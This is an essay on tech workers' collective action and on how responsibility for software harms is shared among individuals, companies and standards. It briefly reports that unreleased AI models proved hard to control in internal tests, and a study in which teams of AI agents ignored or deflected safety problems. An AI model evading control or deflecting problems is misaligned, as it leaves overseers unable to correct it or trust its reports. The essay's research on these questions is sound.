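A larger dispute may be forming at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The article, published by the news site Axios, relies on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and some employees feared that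 executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even when that is costly.

Mills does not say what share of employees hold this view, and the most worried people may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 said senior staff were the most concerned, according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, worried employees could have a lot of leverage, because a company would struggle to replace senior researchers.

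Mills describes a shared fear but no joint demand or threat to stop work, and the staff disagree about the remedy. Some think the problem is fixable, others want the companies to stop training new models, and one option under debate is to keep the strongest models for internal use. The engineers in the invented example had an easier task because they only had to agree to stop one project. If companies do keep their best models to themselves, customers and most outside researchers will be unable to test them, and employees will be among the few people able to report a problem.

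### Are the famous cases typical?

The best check on these stories is *Collective Action In Tech* (Tan and Nedzhvetskaya, 2020), a public archive of protests, petitions, strikes and similar actions by technology workers. Its founders searched English-language news for terms such as "petition" and "strike" near words about employment, and counted only actions by at least two people. The archive listed 506 actions by March 2023. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024), a chapter on AI by the same researchers, covers the decade to 2020, when the archive held over 300 actions, 25 of them about AI.

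Ten of the 25 AI actions opposed a particular contract, as the Maven campaign did. But Maven was unusually large. The archive records 5,000 participants, while seven of the first 13 AI actions with a recorded number had fewer than 300. Many participants in the AI actions also had little in common with Google's engineers. They included content moderators, delivery shoppers and people paid small sums online to label data, and they often objected to how an algorithm treated them rather than to what a customer might do with it.

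Much public attention goes to a few cases. In *What Tech Workers Talk about When They Talk about Collective Action*, Anonymous and Chau matched 477 actions in the archive to discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Ten of the actions drew 47 per cent of the comments. All ten took place in the United States, and nine involved mainly white-collar workers.

Most campaigns also do not withhold labour. Boag and colleagues classified 150 of the archive's ethics-related actions and found 73 letters and petitions but only 11 protest strikes, none of them by a majority of a company's workers. They observe that some campaigns in 2017 and 2018 succeeded with the public support of 1 to 3 per cent of staff, before companies learned to wait out the bad press. A petition shows how many people object but does not commit any of them to refuse.

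Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, also thinks that successes have become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and write contracts that worker pressure cannot end. He counted 153 actions at Google and Microsoft reported in US newspapers up to March 2025. The largest group, 28 per cent, was about pay, benefits and employment status, while 14 per cent were pro-Palestinian or anti-war. His list and the archive shared only about 40 per cent of their actions, so both must be missing many, and successes that never reached a newspaper appear in neither. Neither source records outcomes well enough to calculate a success rate.

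Even a protest that fails may make later protests more likely. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that activism over social issues made activism over pay and conditions more likely at the same company six to twelve months later. They suggest that protesting together builds solidarity and brings workers into conflict with management. Unpopular managers could also explain some of this pattern by provoking both kinds of protest.

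Some workers have formed unions. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, declares that its members are "responsible for the technology that we bring into the world". But according to an article in The Conversation, it represents only a minority of the workforce and cannot bargain for a contract. Workers at Glitch, a much smaller software company, did win a contract in 2021, the first for software engineers according to Boag and colleagues. Such a contract uses workers' power to set rules that management can't withdraw on its own before the contract expires.

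### A permanent voice in German law

German employees can get a hearing from their employer without protesting, by electing a works council. Staff can elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent employees. It represents both union members and non-members, but not senior executives. Elections take place every four years. The employer pays the council's costs and can dismiss a member only for serious misconduct, with the consent of the council or a court.

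The employer needs the council's agreement to act on some subjects, including technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a panel with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. At a German company with a works council, the manager who wanted an app to track workers at all times would have had to negotiate with the council first. Since 2021 the law has also made it easier for councils to bring in an expert, at the employer's expense, when they need to assess an AI system.

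Works councils have much less say over what a company sells, and could not have vetoed Francine's client or a contract like Maven. In companies with more than 100 permanent employees, the council appoints a committee. Management must inform the committee about its business plans, but the committee can only advise. Works councils also may not call strikes. Unions can, but German courts generally allow strikes only over matters that a collective agreement could settle.

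Even works councils' power over technology is limited. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to block a company's rules on using ChatGPT. Employees used their own accounts through a web browser, so the employer could not see what they did and the tool did not count as monitoring.

Workers at larger companies also have a say in strategy. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the top managers. The chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie.

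Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a works council, but those that do are mostly large and employ more than a third of private-sector staff. Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer (2022) reviewed research on works councils and worker-elected directors in Europe and found that most effects on wages and company performance were small or close to zero. That should reassure employers who fear the cost, but it also suggests that these forms of representation give workers only modest power. The research did not cover whether products became less harmful.

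### Power first or rules first?

Many organisers think that rules have little effect until workers have the power to enforce them. Collective Action in Tech, the group that runs the archive, believes that workers' collective strength is the most effective way to make companies behave better. Widder and colleagues similarly argue that practitioners need help building collective power more than help spotting problems. Google's weapons pledge supports this view, since management wrote it when employees were strong and deleted it when they were weaker. The ride-hailing drivers Spitzberg helped already had a good law, but it did little for them until they organised.

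The opposite view is that few workers will ever be able to organise. Many work remotely, and some companies keep teams in separate offices with different access codes, as Jacobin's *Can Tech Workers Stop the Layoffs?* (2022) describes. Employer retaliation was among the most common risks reported by the 29 technology workers interviewed for *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022). Someone whose visa depends on the job has more to lose than the €20,000 in the example. A law against emotion recognition at work protects people even at companies where workers have not organised.

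Competition is another reason to put rules first. After the Pentagon cut back its use of Anthropic's models in early 2026, OpenAI announced a deal within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic's management made the decision to refuse, but a competitor could also have taken the work if its staff had refused. When several companies could supply a product, workers can stop it only by organising at all of them. Technology workers have organised across companies at least once. In December 2016, 2,843 of them signed a pledge not to help build a register of Muslims in the United States, and about ten large companies made similar commitments. The government never pursued the register, though it might have dropped the idea anyway.

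*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that initiatives by AI researchers and engineers can complement formal governance. In Germany, for example, the law protects staff representatives, who then negotiate the detailed rules. American workers have weaker protection. Federal law covers employees who act together over pay and conditions, but it is less clear how far it covers protests about a company's customers. OnLabor, a labour law blog, reports that the acting head of the US labour board thought Google had "arguably violated" the law by firing three employees who opposed its work with the border agency.

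The record of the past decade supports the organisers' view that protest can start change, but also their critics' view that change needs binding rules to last. Google would probably not have given up Maven without the protest. But workers' leverage can disappear within a few years, as it did at Google, so they have good reason to use it while they have it to win a contract or law that management cannot revoke. Where workers lack leverage, legislators have to act first, and could sensibly start by protecting organisers from dismissal.

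### Who elected the engineers?

Workers' power may lack legitimacy even when it is effective. Voters elect the government that runs the military, but they did not elect the 4,000 Google employees who opposed Maven. Those employees' views may also differ from the public's. Widder and colleagues cite evidence that people who work on AI hold different values from the general population, and American technology workers lean towards the Democratic Party. A petition also doesn't show what most of the signers' colleagues think. On Hacker News, many commenters praised the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase for asking politically active staff to leave, while others thought a company could not separate itself from society.

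OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that workers' power need not serve ethical aims. When the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. This was probably the most effective collective threat in the history of AI. The employees may have been right about Altman, but they overrode a board that was meant to restrain the company and that belonged to a non-profit whose stated duty was to humanity rather than investors. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale.

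Defenders of worker activism can reply that nobody elected the executives either, and that engineers often know more about a system's faults. The Google employees who wrote to their chief executive in 2026 said that their "proximity to this technology" gave them a responsibility to speak, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. That is a good argument for listening to them and for protecting those who warn the public, but a weaker one for letting them decide which lawful customers their employer may serve, because knowing how a model fails does not make someone an authority on defence policy.

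Workers don't need a public mandate to withhold only their own labour. When Google's staff refused to work on Maven, the Pentagon found other contractors, so the staff hadn't decided for the country whether the project would continue. The strongest AI models are different, because only a few companies can build them. If a few hundred researchers at two companies stopped work together, they might decide for everyone whether such a model existed, though the executives who now make that decision have no better mandate.

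## What responsibility stays with the individual

Few practitioners will ever have that much power. Most will work under a standard somebody else wrote, and if the product harms people anyway, they may say they did what the standard required. A good rule makes their work easier, because they have fewer checks to remember and fewer arguments to win, but it is less clear that it relieves them of moral responsibility.

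### What moves and what stays

Suppose the company that sells the program for ranking job applicants has adopted a good standard. A separate team tests every version for unfair patterns, and a named executive signs the release.

Most of the task responsibility moves to the testers. The engineer who built the program keeps two small duties that no standard can remove. She has to tell the testers accurately what the program does and pass on anything odd she notices, because they can only test for problems they know to look for.

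Answerability is divided among the people involved. A rejected applicant can demand reasons from the executive, who in turn needs the engineer to explain her part of the work. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that accountability should match what each person contributed. He thinks penalties are less likely to work when they fall on people who could not reasonably believe they were responsible. On this view, the engineer should not have to defend the whole release in public.

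Liability depends on the law. An employer usually pays for mistakes its staff make at work, but an engineer who seals the work, or a manager whom the rules name as responsible, can also be liable. Compensation settles the applicants' legal claim, but it doesn't determine whether the engineer behaved well.

A rule cannot transfer blame. If the engineer saw the pattern and kept quiet, she was wrong to do so no matter who signed the release. But a rule can change the facts on which blame depends, such as what she knew, what she could have done and what others could reasonably expect of her. Before the standard, an engineer who skipped the test might have been negligent, since nobody else was going to run it. Once a competent team runs it, she does nothing wrong by leaving it to them. The rule keeps her from deserving blame, but only for the work the testers have taken over.

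### The problem of many hands

Sharing the work this way can make it hard to blame anyone. More than 900 people who worked in British post offices were wrongly prosecuted because of faults in Horizon, an accounting program. Robinson, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering*, give this as an example of a harm that one person's conduct cannot explain. Developers, managers, investigators and lawyers all played a part.

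Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. The usual solutions hold either the person at the top or the whole group responsible. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) argues that both solutions distort what responsibility means, and that it is better to ask what each person caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) uses these two questions to test the excuses that people in large organisations tend to give.

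Many of the computing students surveyed by Abdalla and colleagues offered some form of the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson replies that if this excuses the first person, it also excuses each possible replacement, and nobody is ever responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had no replacement been available. A developer who builds spyware is a cause of the spying even if another developer would have built it. The excuse still has some force when people are deciding what to sacrifice, because it is hard to demand that someone give up a career for a refusal that will change nothing.

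Another excuse is ignorance, which Thompson accepts only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A manager who rewards a team for launching early and leaves two days for testing cannot use ignorance as an excuse when the tests miss something.

People who say "I had no choice" usually mean all their choices were bad. Thompson borrows an example from Aristotle, in which a ship's captain must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice, and a fair judge would ask what else he could realistically have done. An engineer whose visa depends on her job may have been unable to resign but still able to message the testing team.

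Thompson also recommends describing the harm more precisely. Perhaps no individual caused all the environmental damage from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, there may be no single person responsible for "unfair hiring", but there probably is one responsible for "cancelling the fairness test on 3 May".

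Even so, Thompson concedes that an organisation can do more harm than its members could reasonably answer for, even after investigators have added up all their faults. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider such claims of a shortfall "too quick", and trace them mainly to the method philosophers have used. Whether there is a shortfall depends largely on what counts as a contribution. Suppose five managers vote unanimously to release a harmful product, when three votes would have been enough. None of them could have stopped it alone, so on a simple test of who made a difference, nobody did. A better test is whether someone's vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that would have been sufficient. By this test all five contributed, because each manager's vote is necessary to a set made up of that vote and two others.

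Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the organisation's design. These overseers look for structural faults, such as a review that always happens too late, and correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this and a disaster follows, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster. Overseers need independence from the people they watch and detailed knowledge of the organisation. These needs conflict, because the best information often comes from friendly colleagues.

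Investigators therefore have to find out who did what, even when they don't want to punish anyone. Thompson criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for avoiding this. The commission blamed a "failure of imagination", which didn't show anyone in particular what to change. Software teams that hold "blameless" reviews after a failure could make the same mistake if they leave out people's decisions as well as the blame.

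### Can a company be at fault when nobody in it is?

Some philosophers would assign any leftover responsibility to the organisation itself. Christian List defends this position in *Group Responsibility* (2019), building on his work with Philip Pettit. One of their examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy from top to bottom, yet no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster.

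According to List, a person or group is fit to be held responsible only if they can make moral judgements and act on them, have access to the relevant information, and control the choice. A well-organised company can meet all three conditions through its procedures. For instance, its board can consider a safer option and reject it. A crowd of pedestrians cannot meet them, so if a freak stampede injures someone, no group is responsible.

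List uses the example of a court with three judges to answer the objection that it should be possible to divide a company's responsibility among its members, because it acts only through them. In the example, a defendant is liable for breach of contract only if he did the action, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid.

| Question | First judge | Second judge | Third judge | Most judges |
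|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | No |

Each judge thinks that a different condition is missing, so all three think the defendant is not liable. But if the court votes on each condition separately, it finds by two votes to one that the contract was valid, that it prohibited the action and that he did the action. The court must then apply the law to these findings and hold him liable, although no judge believes that he is.

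A committee could release a program that every member would have stopped. Suppose three reviewers may approve a program only if it is accurate, fair and secure. One thinks it is inaccurate, another thinks it is unfair and the third thinks it is insecure. If they vote on each quality separately, the program passes each vote two to one and goes on sale. Responsibility can't then be divided among the reviewers who supported the release, because none of them did.

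This shows that a group's decision can differ from the views of all its members, so a company can be responsible for an outcome that none of them wanted. The reviewers may still be responsible too, because they could have discussed their views, found that they all opposed the release and asked for another vote. List himself says that individuals can be responsible for the roles they knowingly play in carrying out or authorising a group's decisions, or in designing its procedures. Whoever chose to have the committee vote in this way may be the most responsible.

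Critics insist that only persons can be blamed. The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that when people attribute a belief to a group, they are really describing its members. List replies that economists cannot explain what firms do without treating them as agents with aims, which is a good, though not conclusive, reason to think that they are agents. It may also seem pointless to blame something that cannot feel guilt. List agrees that companies have no feelings or experiences, but on his account responsibility requires judgement and control, not feelings. He also admits that the discomfort of finding nobody to blame proves nothing, since there may sometimes be less responsibility than people want.

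Thompson thinks it matters little in practice whether an organisation is a moral agent. A court can fine a company either way, and human beings will bear the cost. But he rejects holding *only* the organisation responsible, because that makes all its members equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each of them did.

List and Thompson disagree about what a company is, but their views on the individual are compatible. A group's responsibility can add to its members' responsibility without reducing it. A burglar is no less guilty because he had an accomplice, and an engineer who hid a test result is no less guilty because her company had a careless release procedure. A company may deserve credit for accepting blame, but this does not reduce anyone else's blame, so it is misleading to speak of shifting blame from individuals to collectives.

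Rules can still make it easier for everyone to behave well. Williams (2018), in *Regulation Enables*, argues that well-designed, properly enforced regulation does not just restrict companies but allows them to operate in ways society can accept. A law that also binds competitors may remove commercial pressure that discourages an engineer from being honest.

### Young's duty to change the structure

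Thompson and List start from a harm and ask who was responsible for it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young was more interested in what people ought to do next. She developed her social connection model of responsibility for harms that arise when many people pursue their own aims, mostly within the accepted rules. One of her examples was the clothing trade, in which shoppers, retailers and factory owners all help to sustain sweatshops, often without intending any harm. Robinson and colleagues apply her model to software.

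In Young's view, everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to make it just, even if they have broken no rule. This responsibility is about what to do from now on, not about blame, and people meet it mainly by acting together. They do not all have to do the same amount. Young gives four considerations for working out what a person should do, which could apply to hiring software as follows.

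| Consideration | What it means | Who it might point to |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Being able to change the process | Executives at companies that sell or buy ranking programs |
| Privilege | Benefiting from the process, and having room to give something up | Well-paid engineers with savings |
| Interest | Having a stake in change | Applicants with career breaks |
| Collective ability | Already having the means to organise | Unions and professional associations |

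On this model, an engineer who follows a good testing standard may be free of blame for the program's faults, yet still share a duty to help improve the standard or get other companies to adopt it. The engineer could meet this duty by working on committees, policies and company procedures, as Wong proposes, or by joining colleagues who want a better rule. Young also holds that a client's demands do not remove the duty, although they may limit what an engineer can do.

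Robinson and colleagues use deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, to show where such a duty might apply. By one 2019 estimate, 96 per cent of deepfakes were pornography made without the consent of the people shown. Volunteers developed much of the software and shared it openly, and many newcomers wanted only to learn about AI. Project leaders said they could not be responsible for what users did, because their licences let anyone use the code for any purpose.

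The leaders did choose the licence at the start. Changing it later is much harder, because everyone who has contributed code may have to agree and some will be impossible to trace. Robinson and colleagues therefore see the choice of licence as an important opportunity to act responsibly. They mention the Hippocratic licence, which prohibits uses that violate human rights laws.

A licence alone may achieve little. Someone prepared to make abusive videos may well ignore it, and when the discussion site Reddit banned such material, much of the community moved elsewhere. Robinson and colleagues suggest alliances between, for example, developers, legal scholars and the women the videos target. They apply the framework to existing research but do not test whether developers who use it behave differently.

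Young's model has weaknesses. If everyone shares a duty, each person can easily decide that somebody else should go first, and the four considerations give no measure of how much is enough. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that Young was unclear about how people should organise. Including victims among those responsible can also seem harsh, although Young does not blame them. Involving them can help prevent practical mistakes. Some campaigns against sweatshops made workers' lives worse because the campaigners had not considered how the workers lived.

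### "I followed the standard"

How good an excuse this is depends on what was wrong with the standard and what the practitioner knew.

An engineer who followed a sound standard has a complete excuse if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Suppose the ranking program passes a thorough test, and a year later an employer installs a new staff database that records parental leave with a code the program reads as dismissal. As in List's stampede, nobody was negligent, so nobody is to blame. The law may still require the company to compensate the applicants, and the company should explain to them what happened. When the engineer learns of the fault, she acquires a new duty to help correct it and get the standard changed, since the same harm would now be foreseeable.

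The excuse is weaker if the engineer saw a gap. Robinson and colleagues retell a case from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, in which an engineer wrote a program that moved an X-ray device to different heights above a table, as assigned. The task did not mention safety features, and the engineer did not add any. A technician later set the device to table-top height while a patient was on the table, and it crushed the patient.

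It is unclear from the story whether the engineer noticed the danger. If he did, the specification could not excuse his silence, because a short warning might have saved a life. If he did not, Thompson's test for ignorance applies. A competent engineer who builds a heavy machine that moves above people should probably ask what happens when someone is underneath it, regardless of the assigned task. The people who wrote the specification should have asked too, but their failure to do so does not excuse his.

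A person who sees a gap in a standard should usually start by telling whoever owns it. An engineer who perfectly follows the invented rule on rounding might realise that the flood map is ten years out of date. Reporting it takes a few minutes and gives the head of data quality a chance to act. If he ignores a clear warning, most of the blame for what follows is his. If the danger is grave, the engineer may have to do more, such as going to the managing director or a regulator. But it would be unreasonable to expect her to risk her job over every imperfection in a map.

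In the hardest cases, the standard is wrong, and following it carefully causes the harm. For example, the company's standard might require engineers to treat a career break as a sign of low commitment and lower the applicant's score. The people who wrote and approved the standard are most to blame, since they had the authority and the time to consider it. But the engineer who writes the code also knowingly contributes to the harm if she understands what the requirement will do.

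In a 1999 essay, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described an extreme version of this problem through J, a fictional German railway official who has learned that his job is to schedule trains and not to ask what they carry. During the war, some of his trains carry Jews to extermination camps. J says afterwards that he did not know, that it was not his place to know, and that he had done his duty. MacIntyre does not accept this as a full excuse, because J was partly responsible for becoming someone who did not ask. Hardly any software standard has consequences remotely like these, but the example is relevant because J followed his instructions well and still bore some responsibility for his ignorance.

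In ordinary cases, it may be unclear whether a standard is wrong. An engineer who would have chosen a different measure of fairness can reasonably follow the standard anyway, because she might be mistaken and because colleagues could not rely on one another if everyone followed their own standard. She has a better reason to refuse when the wrong is serious and most people who understood the facts would recognize it.

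An engineer should also object openly to a bad rule if she can do so safely. One respondent in Widder and colleagues' study deliberately built a poor way around spam filters. This may have protected some people from spam, but a colleague who read the project's records would have believed that the feature worked. Covert resistance also leaves the rule in place for the next engineer. It is easier to excuse when open objection would cost someone a visa or a livelihood, or when a manager has already punished people for speaking.

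### Saying "I", "we" or "they"

Practitioners do not always agree with philosophers about who ought to accept responsibility. For *Who Should Act?* (2024), Popova and colleagues interviewed 23 people in Scandinavia who worked in interaction design or developed AI systems. They identified three stances, which are described in *Power, Ethics, and Resistance in Tech Work*, an account of a journal club's discussion.

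- People who take the "I" stance accept personal responsibility and often find it emotionally hard.
- People who take the "we" stance share responsibility with a team or organisation, which can dilute it.
- People who take the "they" stance assign it to somebody else, such as ethicists or users.

The same practitioner can move between these stances depending on the situation, so they are not personality types. They also help to explain why shared responsibility is attractive, since an engineer who says "we" rather than "I" can avoid facing a hostile manager alone. But the choice of pronoun doesn't determine who is actually responsible. "We check for bias" is a fair description if the testers have the job and the time to do it, but an evasion if everyone on the team thinks somebody else is checking.

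Other interviews suggest that people combine rules with conscience. Chivukula, Hasib and Li spoke to 12 practitioners and found eight ways they described their ethical role, including following policies and feeling a sense of responsibility. Orr and Davis similarly found that practitioners distribute ethical responsibility among several parties. Durani, Eckhardt and Kollmer (2025), in *Navigating Value Conflicts*, link such differences to moral development. Some developers reason mostly from self-interest, others from social norms and others from broader principles, and this affects whom they blame for a problem and whether they take responsibility for solving it. Two engineers on the same team may therefore interpret a written rule differently, with one seeing it as her whole duty and the other as the minimum.

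New procedures can also unsettle people who were sure of their role. Vakkuri, Rozendaal and Shklovski studied a large European city's organisation as it introduced an ethics toolkit. Technical teams became less certain which responsibilities and decisions were theirs, and some staff felt uncomfortable and vulnerable. This may be because the toolkit made them consider questions they had been avoiding. But a manager who introduces such a toolkit without saying who makes the final decision is asking staff to take a personal risk.

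### Why everyone waits for someone else

Psychologists use the term *diffusion of responsibility* for the way each person in a group is less likely to act because others could. It happens before a harm, whereas the problem of many hands is the difficulty of judging afterward who was responsible.

John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated in 1968 that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others are also aware of it. They asked students to talk to one another over an intercom from separate rooms, then played a recording of what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the recorded seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening.

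The victim may have been about as likely to get help with five listeners as with one. If each of five people had an independent 31 per cent chance of getting help for the victim, the chance that none of them would is about 16 per cent (0.69⁵), compared with 15 per cent for one listener. Similarly, a company that adds four reviewers to a software release might make it almost no safer. The extra reviewers could even make it less safe, because people who see one another doing nothing may take that as a sign that nothing is wrong. These percentages are not estimates for a review team, since checking software is much less urgent than helping a stranger who seems to be dying.

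Companies divide software work into modules, which creates many chances for responsibility to diffuse. Someone responsible for one module can do it well without ever looking at how the whole product affects people. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists modularity as one of four common barriers to responsible work on AI, along with a lack of power to act, organisational culture and the belief that technology is neutral.

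*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents, which often checked the whole system less than a single agent did and were more likely to ignore or deflect problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, and combining this with a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably work. The study covered only Anthropic's Claude models, not people, so its results are at most a reason to try the same remedy with human teams.

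Thompson's case for named overseers does not depend on that experiment. If a standard names the person who must check the whole product, that person cannot assume somebody else will. But colleagues may then become less careful, so the standard should also require anyone who notices a problem to report it.

### The case against letting developers off

*Excuses, excuses* (2025) objects to the idea that developers should leave moral questions to others. It argues that developers are central to the business and science of AI but are treated as marginal in moral decisions, which is morally unjustifiable. It draws on Arthur Applbaum's work on adversary roles, such as that of a lawyer who must argue one side of a case, and on MacIntyre's account of what a professional needs to act as a moral agent. It also uses Thompson's work on many hands to examine developers' excuses.

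Developers' own accounts give the article some support. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* uses interviews with 40 developers to examine how they see their own moral agency and what they think makes a developer ethical. *Excuses, excuses* draws on studies of this kind to conclude that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role, but that they lack a strong community where they can submit their choices for scrutiny, and that many work in places that make it hard to act on their values.

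This objection, like Herzog and Blank's warning about outsourcing moral reflection, is strong against standards that require only compliance but weaker against standards in general. A good standard can also name someone for engineers to consult, give them time to discuss doubtful cases with colleagues and protect those who report a gap.

Asking too much of individual developers is also a danger. In an interview for Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, the researcher Tricia Griffin argues that developers are professionals who make moral decisions with their code and should be treated as such. But professionals such as doctors have both a duty to the patient and the authority to refuse a treatment they consider harmful. Developers with a similar duty but no such authority would be in the same position as Spitzberg and Pei's ethics owner.
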